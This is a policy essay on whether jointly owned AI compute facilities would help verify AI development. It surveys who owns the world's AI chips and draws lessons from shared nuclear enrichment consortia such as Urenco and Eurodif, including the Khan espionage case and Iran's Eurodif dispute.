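# Whether jointly owned compute facilities could make verification of AI development easier

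## What would be jointly owned, and what would have to be checked?

A jointly owned compute facility would be a large data centre for artificial intelligence (AI) that belongs to governments or companies from several states, which decide together what its machines do. The nuclear industry offers a precedent. Since the 1970s, groups of states have shared plants that make fuel for power reactors, including those of the consortia Urenco and Eurodif. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists jointly built "neutral data centers" among the ways rival states might check one another's AI work without giving away secrets. Whether shared ownership would help depends on what happens inside such a site, what a checker would look for there, and who has the machines now.

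### Compute, training runs and large sites

Compute is the specialised computing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes from AI chips, processors that do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. A single addition or multiplication is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that a chip running at full capacity uses about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven. It also reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading chips.

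Analysts measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. The chips process a vast amount of text, images or practice tasks and repeatedly adjust a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. After the run, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who copies them can use the model on other chips elsewhere without repeating the run.

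Serving a finished model to users takes the same kind of chip as training it, so a busy data centre may or may not be training anything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, with roughly half used for research and training and the rest for serving users.

Large training runs need large sites because they need many chips placed close together. The biggest run in Epoch AI's records, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (companies have very likely done bigger ones since without publishing the size). An H100 manages at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training, so a single chip would need nearly 16,000 years. A hundred thousand chips at full speed could finish in 58 days, but in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting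 for data and for one another. Placing them close together reduces that waiting, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers typically concentrate chips in large data centres to reduce communication overhead.

The largest AI data centers are hard to hide. The site that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, holds the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips, cost about $35 billion and has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, roughly what 870,000 American homes use. It was the largest known site until SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee overtook it. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

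Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because of this visibility and three other properties: an owner can shut people out of a machine, anyone with access can count chips, and very few firms make them. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, since they can be copied freely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. That is impressive for an organisation with no power to inspect sites, but it leaves out more than half of the total. Even an outside observer who knows the size of a site cannot tell from that what its chips are computing.

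### What a checker would want to know

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping to an agreed rule. The prover has to produce evidence of what it did, and the verifier has to judge whether a cheat could have produced the same evidence. In AI, the rule might limit the size of training runs or require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. The prover will want to show that it complied without handing over its model weights or trade secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders could check the amount, location and allocation of compute now or soon, but it does not think present techniques can reliably verify a model's inner workings.

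A know-your-customer check requires a compute provider to establish who the customer is, who is behind it and, for large jobs, what the compute is for. Banks must similarly find out who is behind an account. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider verifies the notice before granting access to the machines.

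Uranium enrichment plants pose a similar problem. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. In a modern plant, uranium gas passes through long series of spinning centrifuges, each of which raises the share slightly. The operator can use the same centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond reactor grade by feeding the product through again or connecting the machines differently.

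Worse, most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach the 4 per cent typical of reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, and to get from there to weapons-grade uranium, at 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. (A real plant also loses some uranium-235, which shifts the figures.) A state with an enrichment plant and a store of reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enriching that a bomb requires, which is why the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to such plants, in the form of accounting, inspection and monitoring.

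Like uranium enrichment equipment, AI chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, but their use is harder to check. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample and compare the result with what the operator declared. The nearest equivalent for a training run is its FLOP count, which measures the run's size but indicates little about its purpose. Copying a model's weights also leaves no gap in the accounts, as removing uranium from a plant would.

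### Four senses of "joint"

People call a site joint for reasons that have surprisingly little to do with one another.

Joint ownership may mean that several parties hold shares in a facility. Co-owners can have a vote on what the site does, or they can just be seeking a return. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some data centres of xAI, the developer of Grok, and will own part of Hyperion, a site that Meta is building, often through a joint venture. These investors are joint owners in the plain legal sense, but there is no reason to think that this lets them see what the chips compute.

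Joint ownership may mean joint operation of the facility. The operator hires the staff, controls access to the machines and schedules the jobs, so it knows far more than a shareholder who reads the annual report. Under plans from May 2025 for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI includes in its list of clusters, the Emirati company G42 would build the site and several American companies would operate it in partnership. There can also be another company between the operator and the actual user. At Abilene in Texas, the 2025 plan was for Oracle to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

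A jointly owned site still stands in one country, the host state, whose government controls the police, the roads and usually the power supply. Urenco's partners put plants in several countries, while Eurodif's partners put theirs in France.

The right to inspect does not require ownership. For example, the IAEA inspects enrichment plants in which it owns no shares.

Ownership, staffing, location and inspection are separate choices, and any of them can be joint while the others stay national. A site in France could have American, French and Indian shareholders but an entirely French staff and no foreign inspectors. One state could also own and run a site alone but let foreign inspectors in every week. Here, a site counts as a joint facility only if entities from three or more states own it and make its main decisions together, so that no single state controls it. This definition leaves location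 and inspection open, so the partners would have to settle both.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement, and roughly the present one, is separate control, in which each country and company runs its own sites and no common body inspects them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to audits and reporting duties in the EU, the United States and China, but each authority supervises companies under its own law, and a rival government has no particular reason to believe the results.

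Under inspected national ownership, the present owners would keep their sites and admit outside inspectors on terms all sides accept, as many states do with their nuclear plants.

Some or all of the largest compute sites would be jointly owned. Some people propose this for reasons other than verification. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute, talent and data, mainly to avoid depending on American or Chinese models. Partners with that aim would care a good deal about guaranteed access to the machines, and perhaps less about proving anything to the United States or China.

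Almost any arrangement is better for verification than separate control, so comparing joint ownership with separate control shows little about what ownership itself contributes. A joint facility would probably have inspectors, and if it is compared with a national site that has none, the benefits of inspection could be mistaken for benefits of ownership. A fair comparison would give both sites the same inspection rights and then look at what co-ownership adds, such as having colleagues on the staff, votes on the board, or a role in designing the building.

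### Who has the compute now

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of global AI compute is under American control, 15 per cent is under Chinese control and 5 per cent is in the EU. They rely on Epoch AI's tally of large clusters (groups of chips that work as a single system), which counts clusters by the country where they were located in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from Epoch AI, Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the same American and Chinese figures, but as shares of its own dataset, which does not cover all clusters.

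One newer way to count advanced AI chips is to follow them through customs records, which is possible because nearly all of them go through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents the October 2026 results, and a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds the figure for the latest half-year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead counts chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are located.

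| What the count covers | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute, by the country where it ended up (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Newly acquired compute (何) | first half of 2026 | 78% | no figure |
| AI compute, by owner (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

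The American share is nearly the same under every method, but China's varies by a factor of three, partly because of smuggling. The count by owner excludes chips that reached China in breach of American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 brings China's share to 8 or 9 per cent, close to the customs figure. Roughly a third of the country's compute may therefore have arrived without any regulator's approval, which is a problem for any scheme that begins with a list of chips. 何 reports that China has a larger share, about 18 per cent, when measured by number of chips, but many of those chips are weaker models.

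There seems to be no newer percentage for the EU. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (*The Compute Coalition*, 2026) judge that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less compute than New Carlisle. New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, so the European sites together would hold less than 3.5 per cent of even the 2025 world stock.

Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents made up roughly a quarter of that stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is near 50 million at the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, about a tenth of the total stock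 at the end of 2025. A joint facility may therefore account for a much smaller share of the total when it opens than it would have when its partners signed the contract.

Ownership is as concentrated among companies as it is among countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all the compute they use. The states that would sign an agreement on joint facilities therefore mostly do not own the machines, and the companies that do are often not the ones training models on them.

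## How did shared nuclear fuel plants work, and why were they expected to help inspectors?

The idea that common ownership could make a dangerous technology easier to inspect dates from early 1946, before Urenco and Eurodif existed. At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government had promised to seek some form of international control over them. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Historians usually call their plan the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

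### The argument of 1946

After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the obvious scheme they had started with. Under that scheme, countries would have promised not to build bombs and kept running their own mines and plants, with international inspectors checking on them.

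The inspectors' main problem was that most of the steps toward making a bomb are also steps toward producing nuclear power. An inspector who finds a working enrichment plant learns little about what its owner intends, and has to keep tracking where the uranium goes. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant under national control would need 300 inspectors. (Diffusion, the enrichment method used at the time, pumps uranium as a gas through porous barriers.) Those inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and account books, and every question they asked an engineer would imply that the engineer's government might be lying. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want the job. They also expected full-time inspectors to fall behind the technology, and so risk missing factories that used processes they had never heard of.

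They still called inspection vital, but they wanted to make the inspectors' task manageable by changing who owned nuclear materials and plants. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, the other bomb material. With a licence from the Authority, countries and companies could keep whatever was hard to turn into a weapon, such as small research reactors and some power reactors.

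Under the consultants' plan, only the Authority may run an enrichment plant, so an inspector who finds anyone else running one has found a violation, whatever the plant is for. Where national plants are legal, the inspector has to measure what a plant makes, compare that with what the owner declared, decide whether a discrepancy is an accident, and then persuade other governments that it is not. The plan also gives earlier warning, because a country that opens a forbidden mine reveals that it is breaking the rules long before it has any bomb material.

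This argument is strong, but most of its strength comes from the ban on national plants, and little from shared ownership of the permitted ones. If a treaty closed every enrichment plant on Earth, the discovery of a new one would be just as incriminating. But the consultants wanted atomic power and new medical treatments, and they thought a plan that only banned things would fail, so the Authority's plants would supply what the ban took away. Shared ownership was meant to make the monopoly tolerable, and the monopoly made inspection easy. Inspectors lose that advantage when a shared plant operates alongside lawful national ones.

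Two smaller advantages did come from ownership itself. Because the Authority would design its own plants, it could choose an enrichment method that was easy to audit, or leave a deposit unmined if mining it would be hard to audit. Its inspectors would also be working engineers who knew the field at least as well as the people they were checking. They would see a licensed reactor's operations when they visited to advise its operators.

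The plan also relied on physical facts. A bomb required uranium, rich deposits were few, and turning ore into a weapon took so many large, distinctive installations that the consultants thought no country could hide the whole effort. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants guessed that enrichment would probably always need plants like these, but noted that no law of nature required it.

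Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the argument about danger signals but relaxed the one about ownership. The Authority was to have "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities. At plants making bomb material in quantity, it had to manage production and own the product. Baruch cared more about who ran the plants and who got the material they made, and even this most ambitious scheme of common ownership did not strictly require the Authority to own the plants themselves.

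He also wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto, because he thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The plan failed (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), and no country ever handed its plants to such an authority.

### The weaker case of 2005

In 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts whether multinational plants could help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), makes a careful official case for such plants, although the experts did not all agree on how useful the plants were.

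The experts had to work within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which did not exist in 1946. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept IAEA safeguards, but they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment. The group saw little chance of a binding rule confining enrichment to joint plants. Partnerships would have to be voluntary and national plants would stay legal, which removes the central premise of the 1946 argument. Enrichment technology had also changed, and the group estimated that the centrifuges needed to make uranium for one bomb would fit into a good-sized conference room.

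Several smaller advantages remained. The group measured them against a national plant under existing safeguards, which is also the comparison that matters for compute.

The simplest advantage is that inspectors have fewer plants to visit. Suppose the IAEA has 1,000 inspection days a year. Ten national plants would get 100 days each, while two joint plants with the same total capacity would get 500 each. The gain doesn't depend on who owns the plants. If eight of the ten countries closed their plants and bought fuel from the other two, that would free just as much inspection time. Joint ownership helps here only if it persuades countries not to have their own plants, which it might, because a share in a plant is harder to cancel than a supply contract.

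Mixed staff are a more direct benefit. Anyone diverting uranium from a joint plant would have to do it in the presence of colleagues from other countries, who are there every day and know what normal work looks like. The IAEA group thought it reasonable to expect less diversion the more deeply a multinational team was involved, as long as the team did not collude. It also suggested that the Agency might inspect joint plants less. The 1971 model safeguards agreement already allowed for this by listing a state's nuclear ties with other states among the factors that determine how often inspectors come.

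This arrangement is good for the partners, who have their own people in the building, but its benefit to other countries is less obvious. Those countries see fewer international inspectors and have to trust that the partners are watching one another and would report any problems.

The group also expected joint ownership to discourage breakout, in which the host state expels the foreign staff, leaves the NPT and takes over the plant. The treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea had recently announced its withdrawal. Foreign co-owners cannot physically stop a host from seizing the plant, but their involvement could deter it because the host would have to take their property and break its contracts with them. The group judged that the risk of breakout depended on how well those contracts could be enforced. An expulsion would also be easier to detect than a secret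 diversion of nuclear material.

Finally, a joint plant makes a national one harder to justify. Lawrence Scheinman, a political scientist who later advised the IAEA group, stressed this in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Scheinman 2004), an essay first published in 1981. He argued that a country with access to a reliable, competitively priced joint plant can no longer easily claim that it needs its own plant for fuel, so other governments will look harder at its motives. This is a much weaker version of the 1946 danger signal, because the national plant is still legal and its owner can still cite prestige, exports or distrust of foreign suppliers. But with fewer plausible explanations left, other governments can more easily judge what the plant is for.

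The group weighed these advantages against the risk that partners would take know-how home. It also noted that a joint plant makes a secret programme nearby harder for inspectors to detect if the host country did not previously have the technology. Purchases of unusual parts, research on centrifuges and stray traces of enriched uranium would all look suspicious in a country without a plant, but a joint plant gives them an innocent explanation.

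Some governments questioned the need for joint plants because they thought it would be simpler to strengthen inspection. They meant through the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places so that it can look for undeclared nuclear work. The group largely agreed. It called safeguards and export controls the primary technical barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons, and treated joint plants as a complement to both.

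### Controlling the product

Scheinman wrote that multinational ownership, management or operation "does not offer any significant nonproliferation benefit by itself". His example was reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Suppose five countries jointly owned and staffed a reprocessing plant, admitted inspectors, and each took home a share of the plutonium. The accounts would balance and nothing would have been diverted, but all five countries would hold bomb material. To prevent that, the partners would also have to control how the plutonium is stored, when it is released and what it is used for.

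Enriched uranium for reactors is less alarming, because no one can make a bomb from it without enriching it further, but the same reasoning applies. Partners in a joint plant can see what happens inside it, but if they allow dangerous material to leave, they also need rules for what happens to it afterwards. Baruch had already followed this reasoning when he demanded ownership of the product.

Scheinman took seriously the charge that joint ownership could make matters worse by helping promoters build plants that nobody needed. When people objected that safeguards alone could not prevent a plant's misuse, its promoters could offer joint ownership as the solution. He replied that partners who share the losses will examine a doubtful project more closely than a single government seeking prestige. That seems plausible for a commercial venture, but less convincing where governments join for political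 reasons and expect to lose money. He also warned that an institution can be no stronger than the agreement it rests on, so joint ownership would reinforce a consensus about what the technology is for but could not create one.

### Urenco

The two European consortia applied these ideas only by accident. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges, and they formed Urenco in the early 1970s mainly to share costs and sell enrichment at a competitive price. An enrichment plant on German soil was also politically sensitive at the time, so the first German-owned capacity went into a joint Dutch-German plant in the Netherlands, operated by an international team.

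The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. Its terms, set out in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), allowed each country or its chosen company to take an equal stake in the joint enterprises. The partners agreed not to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A partner that wanted to start a new commercial research programme on centrifuges had to offer it to the joint enterprises first and wait four months for an answer. The partners also promised that the enterprises would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and that nothing from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

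A Joint Committee supervises all this. It has one representative from each government, its chairmanship rotates every year, and its decisions must be unanimous. It decides questions about safeguards and secrecy, approves the sites of major installations, and rules on any proposal to send technology, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries. It can also issue binding directives to the companies. According to the IAEA group, the committee also judges whether a prospective customer is suitable. Urenco's managers and shareholders handle prices, investment and the commercial case for a new plant.

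An early dispute showed how much a partner could do with these powers. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Urenco's enriched uranium to Brazil. International safeguards would cover the uranium, but the contract did not limit what Brazil could do with plutonium extracted from the used fuel. The Dutch government considered this inadequate, and the Germans eventually had to negotiate a new condition that any such plutonium go into an acceptable international store. Scheinman presents this as a success for separating politics from business, because the plants kept running while the governments argued. The dispute was also a case of a partner with a veto checking a customer, and it met Scheinman's own condition about the product. An IAEA inspector could have verified compliance with the original contract but could not have demanded stricter terms.

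The committee's decisions must be unanimous, so one partner can easily block an export. But if two partners suspect the third of cheating, they cannot use the committee to order it to stop, because the suspect can vote against the order. The treaty lets them take a dispute to arbitration unless another party objects on security grounds, and a government with something to hide presumably would object. The treaty's safeguards articles provide for representatives of the partners to visit one another and satisfy themselves that the procedures work. The articles do not create a common inspectorate, and rely on the safeguards of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), British accounting measures and whatever each country has agreed with the IAEA.

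The extent to which Urenco is a joint enterprise has varied greatly over time. In 1974 the partners gave up on a single centrifuge design and let each country continue with its own. They had planned to own every plant equally, but moved to two-thirds national ownership, and by 1981 the national share was 90 per cent. Through the 1980s Urenco was, in practice, a partnership of three national companies that could each design, build and run centrifuge plants alone. The partners later brought all the plants back under one owner. According to Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE share the remaining third.

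The 1993 reorganisation of Urenco matters more for breakout than the shareholdings do. It concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. Any partner may leave the treaty on a year's notice. The IAEA group thought a partner that left could keep running the plant on its territory, but would find it hard to make and assemble centrifuges for new capacity and to rebuild a research programme.

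The division of work therefore slows expansion, but does much less to stop a host from misusing the machines it already has. Urenco's plant at Gronau in Germany, for example, can do about 3,400 tonnes of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. By the standard formula, producing that amount at 90 per cent enrichment takes about 5.4 tonnes of separative work, if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. Gronau could therefore in theory do the work for more than 600 bombs a year. A government would first have to convert the plant to higher enrichment, but it would not need any new machines from the Dutch factory.

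The partners have since allowed their centrifuges to be used in more countries without giving away the designs. Urenco planned a plant in the United States under an agreement that controls the movement of classified information in both directions. In a later agreement, published by the UK government, the three partners recorded that the French company Areva would use Urenco's process and that the two companies would develop centrifuges through a joint venture. Such black-box operation lets a country run a plant, or receive its output, without access to the technology inside.

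All these rules concern commercial enrichment, but Britain has now asked Urenco to support a military programme. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds nothing in the treaties that would let the partners forbid a dedicated British military plant.

### Eurodif

Eurodif was simpler than Urenco. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested in one diffusion plant in France, and each was entitled to enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. Italy, for example, started with 23 per cent. The members meant to use the output in their own reactors, whereas Urenco set out to sell worldwide.

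France ran the plant and kept the most sensitive technology, the porous barriers, to itself. The other European members got a secure supply of fuel and orders for ordinary equipment, and they voted on broad decisions. In 1981, Scheinman believed they had the information they needed to vote sensibly. The IAEA group was less convinced a generation later, when the plant had to change from diffusion to centrifuges. The partners could join in that decision, but they had to rely on a confidential French assessment of the technical risks.

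Scheinman and the IAEA group both rated Eurodif above Urenco as a model for preventing the spread of weapons, for sound reasons. Italy, Spain and Belgium got a secure supply of fuel without access to the enrichment technology, and France, the only country that could misuse the plant, already had nuclear weapons. But neither point depended on checking what France did. The partners had few ways to tell how France used the plant and little reason to care. In 2005 the group still listed France among the countries with enrichment facilities outside IAEA safeguards, so shared ownership had not even brought international inspection.

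Urenco and Eurodif illustrate a conflict between detecting misuse and keeping the technology from spreading, which the general case for joint plants tends to overlook. Foreign staff can only notice misuse if they understand the machines, but people who understand the machines can help build them elsewhere. Urenco's partners all had centrifuge programmes before they joined, so they could work side by side with less risk of spreading the technology. For plants where most partners start without the technology, the IAEA group preferred the Eurodif model, which protects it by keeping foreign staff away from the machines, where they could have watched for misuse.

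### Inspecting a centrifuge hall

IAEA inspectors face the same conflict. The owner of a centrifuge plant does not want outsiders to see how the machines work, and the Agency would rather not train its own staff in a skill that is useful for making bombs. The inspectors have a fairly good solution, which is to look for evidence of what a plant produces without learning how it does so. The IAEA group described this method for plants that declare an enrichment of 5 per cent or less.

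Inspectors do much of their work outside the halls where the centrifuges stand. They verify the declared flows and stocks of uranium, which are hard to falsify because the amounts must balance. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and declares that its fuel is 4 per cent uranium-235 and its waste 0.3 per cent. It should then have about 108 kilograms of fuel, containing 4.3 kilograms of uranium-235, and 892 kilograms of waste, containing the other 2.7. If the measured quantities fall short by more than the instruments' error, some uranium is missing.

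Bookkeeping of this kind would not catch an operator who brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it to 90 per cent and took it away again, because the declared figures would not change. So inspectors also have a right to enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, an arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access. The notice has to be short enough that the operator cannot return the hall to its normal state before they arrive.

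Once inside, inspectors check the visible equipment for rearranged pipework, which could mean that someone has connected the centrifuges for higher enrichment. They take radiation measurements, which can indicate the enrichment of the gas without anyone opening a pipe. They wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, because small amounts of uranium escape from the equipment and a few particles enriched well above 5 per cent would need explaining. They also place seals, which show at the next visit whether anyone has opened what they sealed. None of these steps requires seeing inside a centrifuge. How often inspectors enter and what they do there depend on the design of the plant.

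An inspector can learn the enrichment of a sample without learning anything about the rotor that produced it, whoever owns the plant. In 2005 the IAEA had enrichment plants under safeguards in eight countries. Urenco's three plants were in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The other five countries, Argentina, Brazil, China, Iran and Japan, had admitted inspectors without joining Urenco.

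### Fuel reserves in Kazakhstan and Russia

People often group two later projects with Urenco and Eurodif, although the later two mainly share fuel rather than plants. Both follow another of the IAEA group's suggestions, to guarantee fuel supplies to countries that might otherwise want to enrich uranium themselves. The group thought the IAEA could own a fuel reserve or arrange for a supplier to release one.

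The IAEA fuel bank at Oskemen in Kazakhstan takes the first approach. The Agency owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, about enough for the full core of one large power reactor, and Kazakhstan stores it. The United States, the European Union, a private American foundation and other donors paid for it. A country in good standing with inspectors can buy from the bank if its normal supply is disrupted for non-commercial reasons.

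At Angarsk in Siberia, Russia holds a reserve of 120 tonnes and has agreed to release fuel from it at the IAEA's request. Angarsk also houses the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, a company that Russia and Kazakhstan founded in 2007. Armenia and Ukraine later joined with 10 per cent each, the same as Kazakhstan, which left Russia with 70 per cent. The foreign shareholders bought access to enrichment services but not to the technology, much as in Eurodif. Because Russia has such a large majority, the centre would not count as a joint facility in the sense used here.

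A shareholder at Angarsk learns little more about what happens in the centrifuge halls than an ordinary customer would, and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan has no centrifuges. If either project helps inspectors, it is by removing a respectable reason to build a new enrichment plant elsewhere.

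## Where did the shared nuclear arrangements fall short?

Urenco has a mixed reputation among people who work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2005 the IAEA's expert group cited it as evidence that the multinational concept "can be made to work successfully". Pollack (2011), in *Rethinking Multinational Consortia*, asked whether there had ever been a bigger disaster for nonproliferation than Urenco.

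Nobody has caught Urenco's partners diverting uranium from its plants to make a bomb. But Pollack lists Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea, none of them partners, among the countries that benefited from Urenco's centrifuge technology.

### Khan and the centrifuge designs

Four of those six countries got the technology through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he took a job in Amsterdam at FDO, an engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan had only a low-level security clearance, but he was soon visiting the centrifuge plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating German centrifuge reports into Dutch. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help.

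A colleague became suspicious of Khan and reported him, and in 1975 FDO moved him away from centrifuge work. That December he went to Pakistan on holiday and stayed. He had copied centrifuge designs and collected the names of the companies that supplied the parts. The supplier list may have been nearly as useful as the drawings, because few firms could make such parts and many were willing to sell them. Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta and was making weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

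Khan then sold enrichment technology abroad. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, holds him and his network responsible for covert transfers to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 before it had a working plant. Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, is based on a Dutch design that Khan had copied.

Joint ownership was partly to blame. The German reports were at Almelo because the partners were sharing their technology, and they needed translating because the partners spoke different languages. Pakistan's second centrifuge model, the P-2, followed a German design. The partnership therefore led to the loss of two countries' designs instead of one's, and it made the security of German secrets depend on the vetting of staff at a Dutch subcontractor.

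But a purely Dutch programme would very probably have leaked too. The Netherlands had worked on centrifuges for years before Urenco existed, Khan's employer was a private Dutch company, and the Dutch authorities were responsible for his clearance. Iraq later got its centrifuge designs from German engineers who had worked for a German contractor. The modern centrifuge had also reached the West from a national programme. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union had captured in the war, helped develop it there and rebuilt it from memory in the United States after his release in the 1950s.

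The partners have since tightened their rules. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe a common system of data protection, backed by national counterintelligence agencies, that dates from at least the mid-1990s. Urenco's joint venture with the French, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), now holds the centrifuge know-how, and the enrichment plants are in principle black boxes even to the companies that run them. Hibbs and Rengifo call some exceptions "gray" areas. For example, a few people at the American nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary have received classified design information to judge whether the plant was safe.

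No theft on Khan's scale has come to light since. The drawback of this protection is that Urenco's own staff now run machines they are not supposed to understand fully. The Khan affair pushed Urenco towards the secrecy that Eurodif had practised from the start, which makes it harder for partners to notice when something is wrong.

Eurochemic, an older European consortium that ran a plant in Belgium to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, spread its technology by publishing it. Pollack, drawing on 1994 reporting by Hibbs, writes that Eurochemic had published plant schematics, process flow charts and operating results by 1970, and that North Korea's reprocessing technology came from there. The sharing was deliberate, since Scheinman describes Eurochemic as a training centre set up to teach its members how to reprocess fuel, and he counts it as a success by that standard. It is a poor model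 for anyone who wants to keep a technology contained, but that is because of its purpose, and a single owner with the same publishing policy would have had the same problem.

### Iran's loan and Italy's unwanted uranium

Eurodif kept its technology secret but had disputes with two of its members over money and fuel. In 1974 the Shah's government agreed to lend France $1 billion towards the enrichment plant. Iran also acquired an indirect stake of about 10 per cent through Sofidif, a company it owned jointly with the French. The stake entitled Iran to about the same share of the plant's output, which it would have needed to fuel the large fleet of power reactors it planned.

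After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for its loan back. France held on to the money, and Eurodif claimed compensation for the broken contracts. Iran later revived its nuclear programme and asked for its share of the uranium, but France refused, saying the old supply contract had lapsed. By the time the two governments reached a final settlement in December 1991, France had agreed to return about $1.6 billion including interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

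Iranian officials have cited this episode ever since as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel and needs its own enrichment plants. Joint plants are meant to remove the excuse for national ones by giving each country a secure share in a common plant. Iran's share instead gave it an excuse for a national plant, which is a serious problem for that theory.

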